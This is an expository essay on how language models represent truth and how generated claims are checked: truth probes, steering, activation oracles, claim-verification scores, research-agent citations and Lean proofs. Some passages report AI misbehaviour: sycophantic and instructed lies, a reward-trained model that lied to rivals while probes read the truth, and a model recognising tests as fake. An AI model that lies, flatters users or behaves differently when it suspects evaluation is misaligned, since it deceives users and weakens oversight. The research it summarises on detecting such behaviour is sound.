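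The design of the probe can cause errors too. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 16 models with statements that were true, false or neither. Probes with only two categories often labelled the "neither" statements true or false with high confidence. Probes with a third category did much better.

Even a perfect reading of a model's beliefs would not establish the facts, because those beliefs can be false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that further training can implant claims that then behave much like genuine knowledge, although claims that contradict basic facts about the world remain brittle. It is also unclear which beliefs to look for when a model plays a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what it says as a helpful assistant in five separate samples, without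 any incentive to lie. Researchers can then test whether a probe still recovers that belief when the model plays someone who denies it. However, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found that when a prompt tells a model to deceive, probes follow the answer it was told to give rather than the truth.

Coherence was an early problem for probes. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's probes were trained on statements with no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

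Poulis and colleagues partly explain this failure. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative city sentences mislabels nearly all the negated ones, as if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe works on both. So the model does represent the effect of "not", at least for simple sentences, but a probe applied to too early a layer misses it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also work when "and" or "or" joins two of them, though less well for "or" on several topics.

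### How far one direction reaches

Recent studies disagree most about whether models represent truth uniformly. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes trained on different tasks, found little similarity between the probes, and concluded that models probably have several "irreconcilable" geometries of truth.

Ying and colleagues object that a probe can fail on a new task even if a shared direction exists, because training on one task may not find that direction. They built sets of true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

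They also collected two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model a multiple-choice question in science or mathematics, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and suggested an answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as a lie. For expectation-inverted lies, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. The table combines their results with those of Poulis and colleagues.

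| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| City sentences, layers 4–10 | The same kind of sentence with "not" | about 0 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Equations with one operation | Simple, negated and paired city sentences | 0.96 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Any one of the five kinds of statement | Sycophantic lies | about 0.55 | Ying and colleagues |
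| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of statement | about 0.28 | Ying and colleagues |

A probe trained on the five-city sentences themselves reached 0.82, so an inability to count does not fully explain the 0.57. The 0.28 would make sense if the activations still reflected literal truth under the inverted instruction, because a probe trained to label the false statements as honest should then get ordinary statements backwards.

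Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the kinds of statement and lie together, and it did well on every kind. This is the strongest recent evidence for a general truth direction. But the probe may be combining several narrow signals in the model rather than detecting a single general one, a possibility the researchers consider. They also warn that even a broadly trained probe could miss a new kind of lie.

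The direction a probe finds also depends on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were almost at right angles to those found without the question. Their models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, and their harder sentences were also longer, which may account for some of the failures.

Post-training seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement detected such lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. After post-training, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Their evidence is a correlation, so the sycophancy could equally have caused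 the shift.

### Does changing the signal change the answer?

The last of the four standards is use, which researchers test much as they did with the Othello network, by altering the activations and observing the output. Marks and Tegmark prompted a model to label a statement such as "Paris is in France" true or false, then shifted its activations along their truth direction. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* reports that they did this both from true to false and from false to true, and measured how far the model's answer moved. A good experiment also needs shifts of the same size in random directions, because any large enough disturbance may change an answer.

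This is good evidence that the signal affects the model's output when someone asks whether a sentence is true, but weaker evidence about ordinary answers. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a more demanding test, in which a user who is about to go out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that belief to give advice. Interpreting the result still requires some idea of what the model is trying to do, because a system trying to deceive the user would also do better with true beliefs.

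Some interventions affect ordinary answers. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues shifted activations along a truth direction while a model was answering questions, and its answers became more truthful. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues found much smaller effects. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability of the right answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Shifts along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which improved the odds of the right answer by about 5%. Shifts along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced the odds by about 7%.

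Steering the model with the direction that best detected falsehoods overall made its answers slightly worse. One reason may be that this direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the questions tested only facts. The shifts that did help mostly made the model more confident in answers it already had right, and had almost no effect where it initially favored the wrong answer.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Reward training produced a model that answered falsely in every trial involving a rival, yet a probe could read the truth from its activations without error. The researchers pushed the activations along the probe's direction at four strengths, with 1,000 trials at each, but the model never answered truthfully. Perfect decoding therefore didn't enable them to correct the model's answers, though the pushes may have been too weak, since they were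 at most 8.6% of the typical size of the activations.

### Putting internal states into words

Since a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, researchers have looked for more flexible ways to read activations. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built them by training copies of a model on about a million examples. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at those positions. Some training questions are about the other model's instructions or the words before and after a passage, and others are yes–no questions such as "Is this statement true?"

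The oracles can find things that don't appear in the text. One test used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Another test used models trained on the tastes of 100 fictional people. Given only the activations for a sentence containing a name, the oracle correctly named details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles also often guess, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

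*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns of a further problem for questions of truth: an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Given the activations for "Paris is in Germany", it could recover the sentence and judge it false using its own knowledge of geography, even if the model under study had never assessed it. A fair test would have to use facts that only the model under study has learned, as with the fictional people. Karvonen and colleagues also found that an oracle could detect hallucinations from the activations at a single token, but simple prompting did well at this too.

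In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced another method, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how small changes in the activations affect which tokens the model is likely to write, now or later, and averages these effects over a thousand prompts. Applying the average to a new activation gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, whether or not they appear in the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read search results that contained planted instructions, the list showed that it had recognised them as an attack. In some safety tests the list included "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding representations could cause harmful behaviour that had not appeared before.

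The safety tests therefore provide evidence of use, but the model used an assessment of its situation. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpreting an AI system should include identifying its attitudes to propositions, such as a belief that it is hot outside. Ideally, researchers would log all the relevant attitudes over time. A list with "fake" at the top falls short because it doesn't specify which proposition the model rejects. The basic method also finds only concepts that fit into a single token.

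The absence of such a word doesn't mean that the model represents what it is writing as true, either. Anthropic reports that Claude could still recall simple facts when researchers blocked the representations that the lens picks out. A model could presumably also produce a wrong birthday without any word about its accuracy appearing in the list.

### Answers that don't follow the signal

According to *Not One Belief*, Orgad and colleagues found that a model may encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the same pattern in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), where linear probes recovered correct answers from models that gave wrong ones.

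Sycophancy is a more familiar example. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on sycophantic lies, and it separated them from honest answers with an AUROC above 0.95. The model's activations thus distinguished the two cases, yet the model still gave the answer the user had suggested. But the probe may have detected that the model was giving in to the user rather than that the answer was false.

Training does not guarantee that a model's answers will match its internal signal of whether a statement is true. A model that distinguishes false claims from true ones may be better at continuing a mistaken author's text with more mistakes, so information about truth can be useful to the network even when its output is false.

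The confidence a model acts on can also differ from the signal that best indicates whether its answer is correct. *Not One Belief* summarises an experiment in which models answered a question, stated their confidence and later decided whether to give the answer to a user. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, whereas the calibrated probabilities of the answer's tokens tracked correctness. In Google's Gemma models, shifting the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

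A developer could run a probe alongside the model and withhold any answer that it marks as false, which would be output suppression with a better-informed filter. She could also reward the model when its answer agrees with the internal signal that the probe reads, but training might produce agreement by changing the signal instead of the answer. Neither method would correct Archive's outdated name for the mayor, because its activations would presumably mark that name as true.

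## How are generated claims checked against sources, and how well?

Anyone who compared Archive's answer with the county's list would see that the mayor's name was out of date. Longer answers are harder to check, because one paragraph can contain dozens of claims that need different sources. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports that in biographies written by the ChatGPT of early 2023, the average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones.

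Programs that check generated claims usually work in five steps. They split the answer into single claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, search for evidence, judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and revise or withdraw the claims that fail. Language models perform most of these steps, including the judging.

Suppose someone asks about the public library in Millford, an invented town, and an assistant answers: "The library opened in 1932. Ada Hill designed it and the swimming pool. It closed for repairs in 2024." The first step gives four claims:

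1. The library opened in 1932.
2. Ada Hill designed it.
3. Ada Hill designed the swimming pool.
4. It closed for repairs in 2024.

The program then writes "Millford's public library" in place of "the library" and "it". The replacement in claim 4 is a guess, because "it" could also mean the pool. An encyclopedia article about the library confirms claims 1 and 2 but doesn't mention the pool or the repairs. A council notice confirms that the library closed in 2024, and a local history site names someone else as the pool's architect.

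The program can now delete claim 3 or replace Hill's name with the one on the site. Deleting the claim is output suppression, while replacing the name makes the answer depend on the source, since the program would have written a different name if the site had given a different one. *PASS-FC* (2025) describes FactCheckGPT, a checker whose eight steps end with correcting the false claims and revising the whole answer. Many other tools stop at the verdict because they are meant to score models.

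### FActScore and SAFE

Min and colleagues turned the procedure into a score. For an answer y and a chosen source C,

f(y) = (number of claims in y that C supports) / (number of claims in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts it answers. If C is the encyclopedia article, the Millford answer scores 2/4, or 50%.

The score measures support from a source that users have chosen to trust, which may itself be wrong. The formula also assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia because these roughly satisfy the assumptions. Their annotators assessed biographies of 183 people and found FActScores of 42.5% for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which could search the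 web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found support for about 94.5% of the claims in GPT-4o's 100-word biographies and 90.5% in its 500-word ones. Their checker could also search the web, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones. The longer biographies did worse mainly because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably.

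Checking claims against a fixed source marks true claims as unsupported when the source doesn't cover them. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty says that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Wikipedia's article on the film supports this, but its article on Flaherty doesn't, so FActScore counts the claim as unsupported.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, replaces the fixed source with Google Search. A language model rewrites each claim and checks whether it is relevant to the question. It then writes search queries, five by default, reading the results of each before writing the next, and gives a verdict. SAFE would probably find the council notice about the library, which would raise the Millford answer's score to 3/4 even though the answer is the same.

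Zhao and colleagues compared both methods with their own, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only if Wikipedia doesn't support the claim. Three people with full access to the internet judged 786 claims from biographies.

| Checker | Source | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70% | $0.02 | under 1 minute |
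| SAFE | Five searches per claim | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one search | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

More searching didn't help SAFE much because many of its results were duplicates and some were misleading snippets without context. FActScore's figure is low partly because of the test, in which people could look beyond the one page that FActScore used.

A short answer can get a high FActScore by leaving things out. To discourage this, SAFE also compares the number of supported claims, S, with a desired number, K. If the answer has N claims in total, then

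precision P = S/N

recall R = S/K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

An answer with 12 supported claims out of 15 has a precision of 0.8. If K is 20, its recall is 0.6 and its final score is 0.69. Adding supported claims raises the score, regardless of which facts they state.

### Where the steps go wrong

Splitting text into claims works fairly well. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 randomly chosen passages. Eleven of the splits (9%) had problems. In five, the meaning had shifted slightly, and in three, the passage needed further splitting. Correcting the problems hardly changed the scores.

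A program can also split text too finely. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives an example in which SAFE produced four separate claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The last claim implies the other three, so one piece of information counts four times. Other statements lose their main point when split, such as the paper's example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A program could confirm that Congress impeached Johnson and still have no evidence about the precedent.

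Rewriting a claim to make sense alone means deciding how much context to restore. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the claim that John Smith supports government regulations is taken from a text about one particular area. A checker might find that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare and call the claim false, although this evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence. Such omissions are hard to spot by reading the claim, so the paper proposes measuring whether adding context changes the verdict. Extracting claims from the whole answer at once preserves more context, but *VeriFact* (2025) reports that this often misses important facts.

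Judging whether sources support a claim is difficult even for people. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with up to ten search results each. When three annotators judged the same 50 claims, they all agreed on 82%. Of the 320 claims, the annotators found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 2.8%. For another 40%, the results neither confirmed nor contradicted at least part of the claim. "Unsupported" in such a score therefore mostly means that the search found too little, and a user who reads it as "false" will reject many true claims.

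Automatic judges often accept claims on too little evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker may treat a statement with several parts as one claim and accept it because a source confirms some of the parts. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) borrows a distinction from argumentation theory between evidence that licenses a claim and evidence that only accompanies it. For example, a page that mentions Ada Hill, Millford and 1932 may be about her wedding, in which case it may not support a different claim about her that involves the same place and year.

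According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting a claim into parts improves verdicts only when each part has its own evidence and the judgements on the parts are reliable. When those judgements are noisy, splitting can make no difference or make the final verdict worse.

### How the errors add up

Suppose a program splits and rewrites claims correctly 95% of the time, finds the right evidence 90% of the time and judges that evidence correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and any of them spoils the verdict, the share of correct verdicts is

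0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

At 77% accuracy, about 15 of the verdicts on a 20-claim answer will be correct on average. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.77²⁰, or about 0.5%.

In real systems, failures at different steps tend to affect the same claims, because a vague claim leads to a vague query, which brings up pages that are hard to judge. If the failures overlapped completely, 90% of the verdicts would be correct. A failed step can also produce the correct verdict by luck, as when the search finds nothing about a false claim and the program labels it unsupported.

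Errors also cluster within an answer. If the program confuses Millford with another town of the same name, it may get all four verdicts wrong. At the same average accuracy, clustering produces more answers with every verdict right and more with many wrong. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims, and none between claims further apart, but they measured the errors of the model that wrote the text. A checker's errors may be more closely related if it reuses a misleading page for several claims.

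SAFE's 84% agreement with people is reasonably close to the 81% (0.90 × 0.90) that the calculation predicts for claims that are already separate, as they were in that test. Even at BAFE's 89%, the chance that all 20 verdicts are correct is only about 10% if errors are independent. These checkers can show that one model makes fewer unsupported claims than another, but the label "checked" on a long answer is a weak guarantee.

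### The database argument

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that connecting a model to a database only makes its answers more convincing. If developers train the model on the database, this only shifts the probabilities of the model's next words. The model becomes more likely to repeat what the database contains, but nothing ensures that it will. If the model instead consults the database while answering, it writes its query by producing likely text, and it may write the wrong query or misinterpret the result. They gave the example of GPT-4, which often failed to put problems into a form that the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha could accept.

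The part about training is right. Archive would have the same problem with the mayor if its developers had trained it on a perfect copy of last year's county list.

AI systems that can consult sources still get facts wrong. Perplexity would have had a perfect FActScore if it had copied from the right Wikipedia pages. Instead, it said the baseball player Eric Hacker was Pitcher of the Year when he had been Pitcher of the Week, and it dated the fighter Glover Teixeira's US citizenship to 2023 instead of 2020. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported claims and found that in a third of them, a single sentence on Wikipedia contradicted the names, numbers or other words in the claim.

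Lookups can fail, but we can't infer from that how often they do. People also ask librarians the wrong questions and misread books. Search results greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on FreshQA's questions about recent facts. Accuracy wouldn't have risen as much if the retrieved text had only made answers more convincing, so most of the additional correct answers must have come from the pages.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two more recent tests of research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write reports with citations. In a 2025 test with 100 research tasks, the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In DRACO, a 2026 test based on requests people had made to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual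 accuracy. The two tests used different tasks and scoring rules, so DRACO's lower scores don't show that agents got worse.

When models consult sources, their answers therefore do depend on those sources, but not reliably enough for a reader to skip them. Retrieval can achieve more than the database argument implied, but the steps identified in that argument still fail.

### Where research agents lose the evidence

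A research agent usually consists of several language-model components. Searchers read pages and extract or summarise the relevant parts, researchers turn these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as players pass it on.

The study tested three leading open-source agents on 20 tasks and compared each component's output with its input. A sentence counted as a mistake if the input didn't support it (a hallucination), if it relied on uncited input, or if it omitted citations it should have carried over. The table shows the share of sampled sentences that were mistakes.

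| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: extracted passages | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher: written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, which writes the chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Components that dealt with one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's searcher summarised all the pages from a query together, which helps explain its much higher error rate. Current models can evidently report what a single page contains. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests roughly this ability by asking a model to answer using only a document it is given. A good result doesn't show that the model can combine twenty pages and keep track of which page supports which claim.

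The three agents use different models, so differences in their rates can't be attributed to their designs alone. TrajectoryKit uses a small open model throughout, while MS-Agent's orchestrator is GPT-5. The judge, GPT-5 mini, also makes mistakes. Its labels matched people's labels for 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report came from the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest involved citations. Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it passages from the sources instead of the researchers' notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by about 5 percentage points, without loss of quality.

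Citation tests usually assume that the cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* distinguishes invented web addresses from real pages that don't support the claim, and notes that most benchmarks for research agents don't test for invented addresses.

Checking claims also cannot reveal what a report leaves out. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests for such omissions, using chains of linked Wikipedia topics. Each of its 144 research questions has a hidden list of relationships that a thorough report might cover, and a language model judges which of them appear. The score combines how many main directions a report covers with how far it pursues them. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51.0%.

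A good researcher might reasonably omit some of these relationships, so 100% isn't a realistic target. Claude Opus 4.8 also selected the topics and wrote the questions, which may have favoured its successor. But a report can cite every source correctly and still omit a fact that would change the reader's mind.

### Is the citation the reason for the claim?

Suppose the Millford assistant learned in training that the library opened in 1932. It writes the date from memory, then searches for a page that agrees and cites the encyclopedia. Researchers call this post-hoc attribution. The citation is correct, but the assistant didn't use the encyclopedia to produce the claim. A reader who follows the link will find the date there and may never notice that the source was found afterward.

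When the facts have changed or its memory is wrong, an assistant that looks only for agreement may pass over three pages with a different date and cite the one that matches its memory. Its citations will look accurate on the benchmarks above, because those benchmarks compare each claim only with the page cited for it.

Testing this requires changing the source. A researcher can give the assistant a copy of the encyclopedia article with the opening date changed to 1934 and repeat the question. If the assistant still answers 1932 and cites the altered page, it wasn't reporting what it had read. If the answer changes to 1934, the page influenced it. The researcher can also remove the page, but the answer might then stay the same because another source gives the same date.

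An assistant is sometimes right not to follow an altered page. If five other pages give 1932, it should either mention the conflict or keep 1932 and cite one of those pages. The test is clearest with invented facts that the model can't have learned in training, such as the founding date of a fictional company.

Hirsch and colleagues' method comes close to such a test without changing any source. For each sentence, a judge looks for supporting passages in the component's input and checks whether the sentence carries their citations. This can expose a decorative citation, because the passage that supports the sentence would have a different citation. But a sentence also passes if the component wrote a fact from memory and the same fact happens to be in its input.

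### Checking without sources

Checking an answer with the model that wrote it takes the fewest resources. A program can prompt the model to judge whether each claim is true, or compare several of its answers to the same question, but the comparison misses any error that the model repeats.

Min and colleagues measured how much sources help in checking claims. They asked ChatGPT to judge claims from biographies written by three systems, first from memory and then with passages from Wikipedia. The table compares the share of claims ChatGPT accepted with the share that people found to be supported.

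| Author of the biographies | People | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| Perplexity | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT checked claims without sources, it accepted 90% of those in its own biographies, although people found support for only 58%. It overrated InstructGPT's biographies by even more, so a preference for its own writing can't be the whole explanation. Both models came from OpenAI and probably learned from much of the same text. A judge based on Meta's LLaMA, also working without sources, accepted only 37% of Perplexity's claims and ranked Perplexity last, while people ranked it first. Perplexity had found facts on the web that the judge presumably hadn't learned.

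These models are from 2023, and newer ones have more factual knowledge. But a model's errors as a checker are still related to its errors as a writer, because both depend on the same parameters and therefore on the same gaps and popular misconceptions in the training text. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are false. A checker with unrelated errors that catches 80% of false claims leaves two in the answer. If the model checks its own claims, and seven of the ten are misconceptions it learned in training, it accepts all seven, catches 80% of the other three, and leaves between seven and eight.

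Using a different model as the checker helps to the extent that it makes different errors from the writer, and two models trained on similar web text will share many errors. Giving the checker a source helps more, because the source may contain information the writer lacked. When ChatGPT estimated the accuracy of its own biographies, it was off by about 7 points with Wikipedia passages and 32 without them, though even with the passages it still erred towards accepting claims.

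### Invented quotations in a book about truth

In May 2026 the media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth. In *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, published a week later, The New York Times identified more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the parts it examined. Rosenbaum took responsibility for the errors. He had disclosed in the book that he used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing.

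The quotations were wrong in different ways. The technology journalist Kara Swisher never said the words the book attributed to her. Two passages supposedly from a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett weren't in it, and she also considered them wrong. A remark by Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, was genuine but came from a radio interview, not the book Rosenbaum named. A quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre began with his words and continued with words he didn't recognise.

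A checker that only compares meanings could have passed some of these quotations. McIntyre told the newspaper that the ideas agreed with his work, so a search would probably have found pages that support what the quotation said. But a quotation must also match the speaker's exact words. For Broussard, a search would have found the exact words, but a careless judge might not have noticed that the source was wrong.

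Rosenbaum (2026) reports in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, an October article for *Fortune*, that 26 quotations in his book failed scrutiny. The book had gone through five rounds of editing with more than 4,000 tracked changes. By his account, the editors caught dead links, false identification numbers and quotations without a source, but missed some errors that read smoothly. He also writes that AI tools altered quotations during editing. He asks ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and prints its reply, but that reply is not reliable evidence of what the company thinks.

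In another case in 2026, the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article that falsely quoted Scott Shambaugh, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Ars Technica's rules already prohibited unlabelled AI-generated material.

Quotations are among the easiest claims to check. A program can compare the words letter by letter with the named source without judging what they mean. It does need the source's text, so someone may first have to find a copy of a printed book or transcribe a radio interview.

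## What can serve as ground for a claim?

Comparing a quotation with the book it came from shows only that the book contains those words, and the book may be wrong. An encyclopedia may give 1932 as the year Millford's library opened because its editor took the date from a newspaper, whose reporter had asked the town clerk. Each source supports the date only if the source is reliable, and its reliability is a further claim that needs support. Ancient sceptics argued that such a chain of support must go on forever, return to an earlier claim, or stop at a claim that nobody has justified.

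In practice, people stop asking for further grounds when they reach a source they can test by other means. A thermometer in melting ice should read 0 °C, and someone who has checked this has a reason to trust it in a bath. The check relies on beliefs about ice, as a sceptic can point out, but it at least includes something besides the thermometer's own readings. By contrast, a language model's confirmation of its own answer is circular.

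The table compares five kinds of ground at which a chain might stop.

| Ground | What it establishes | How it fails | Claims it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A statement follows from given axioms and definitions | The formal statement isn't the intended one | Mathematics, and programs or designs with a mathematical description |
| Executed computation | What a program outputs for certain inputs | Bugs, bad data, or a calculation that answers another question | Sums, counts, finite searches, simulations |
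| Measurement | What an instrument registered in one sample at one time | Faulty instruments, odd samples, conclusions that go too far | Physical quantities and events |
| Record | What someone entered, and when | Mistakes, gaps, old entries, misreading | Offices, prices, past events |
| Testimony | That someone asserts the claim | Ignorance, bias, deceit, copying | Almost anything people can put into words |

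False claims are least likely to get past the grounds near the top, but those grounds apply to the fewest claims. Most questions people ask an assistant, such as who the mayor is or when a train leaves, depend on records and testimony.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A person or a language model writes the definitions and the statement to prove, then the proof, usually as a series of short commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases". Lean expands these commands into detailed steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed set of rules. The kernel treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof is much like checking that a program never adds a number to a name. An author can fill a gap with the word "sorry", but Lean prints a warning,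 and a finished proof must not contain the word.

Readers can accept a machine-checked proof without trusting its author, because one bad step makes the check fail. They still have to trust the checker's kernel and the axioms, which many mathematicians and programmers have examined, and they have to trust that the formal statement is the one they care about.

Suppose someone formalises Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and forgets the word "prime". Lean will accept a very short proof, since 4 is 1 + 3, 6 is 1 + 5, and so on. The proof is valid, but it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot. If a theorem is about numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about them.

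When a formal statement is false, failed attempts to prove it can reveal the error. *AI4SLT* (2026), which used AI agents to formalise part of statistical learning theory, describes three false statements that had survived several rounds of review by the AI itself. The agents kept leaving "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, and proposing ever larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. If a statement is true but isn't the one intended, its proof can succeed, so the mistake doesn't show up this way.

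Even careful people often make mistakes of this kind. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers formalised and reviewed 50 statements by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 formalisations. In seven other cases, they found that the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The paper also reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had received 511 corrections for wrong formalisation by 2 October 2026.

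Automatic translation of ordinary problems into Lean can do much worse. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 statements that Lean had proved and found that almost 23% merely equated something with itself. The paper estimates that only about 43% captured the original problem, though this figure is based on one person's review of 45 examples.

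Researchers have tried several ways to catch a wrong formal statement, one of which applies to problems with a single answer. If a problem asks for the positive solution of x² = 9 and the translator drops "positive", Lean will accept both 3 and −3, which shows that the formal statement is wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) flagged 5.4% of its statements this way, in a test that deliberately started half of the translations from a wrong answer. The method misses any mistake that still leaves only one provable answer.

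Another option is to ask a language model whether the two versions match. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) looked at ten pairs of formal statements in which GPT-5.2 had accepted one and rejected the other. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine of the pairs. One pair was identical word for word, and GPT-5.2 had given one copy 10 and the other 2. *M2F* (2026), a project that formalises textbooks and papers, therefore relies on human experts for this comparison and uses model reviewers only to sort the work. Its stated reason is that the reviewers may share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the statements. (In its textbook material, the experts found nothing to change.)

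So the regress comes back, but with less to check. An expert who would need months to check a long proof may need only an hour to check that a page of definitions and one formal statement mean what they should.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an unreleased internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

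OpenAI made its first withdrawals within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others took from it. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the withdrawn manuscripts belonged to a cluster without Lean proofs. The company says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The three withdrawals are a small share of the 722 papers, but they reflect only the errors found by then.

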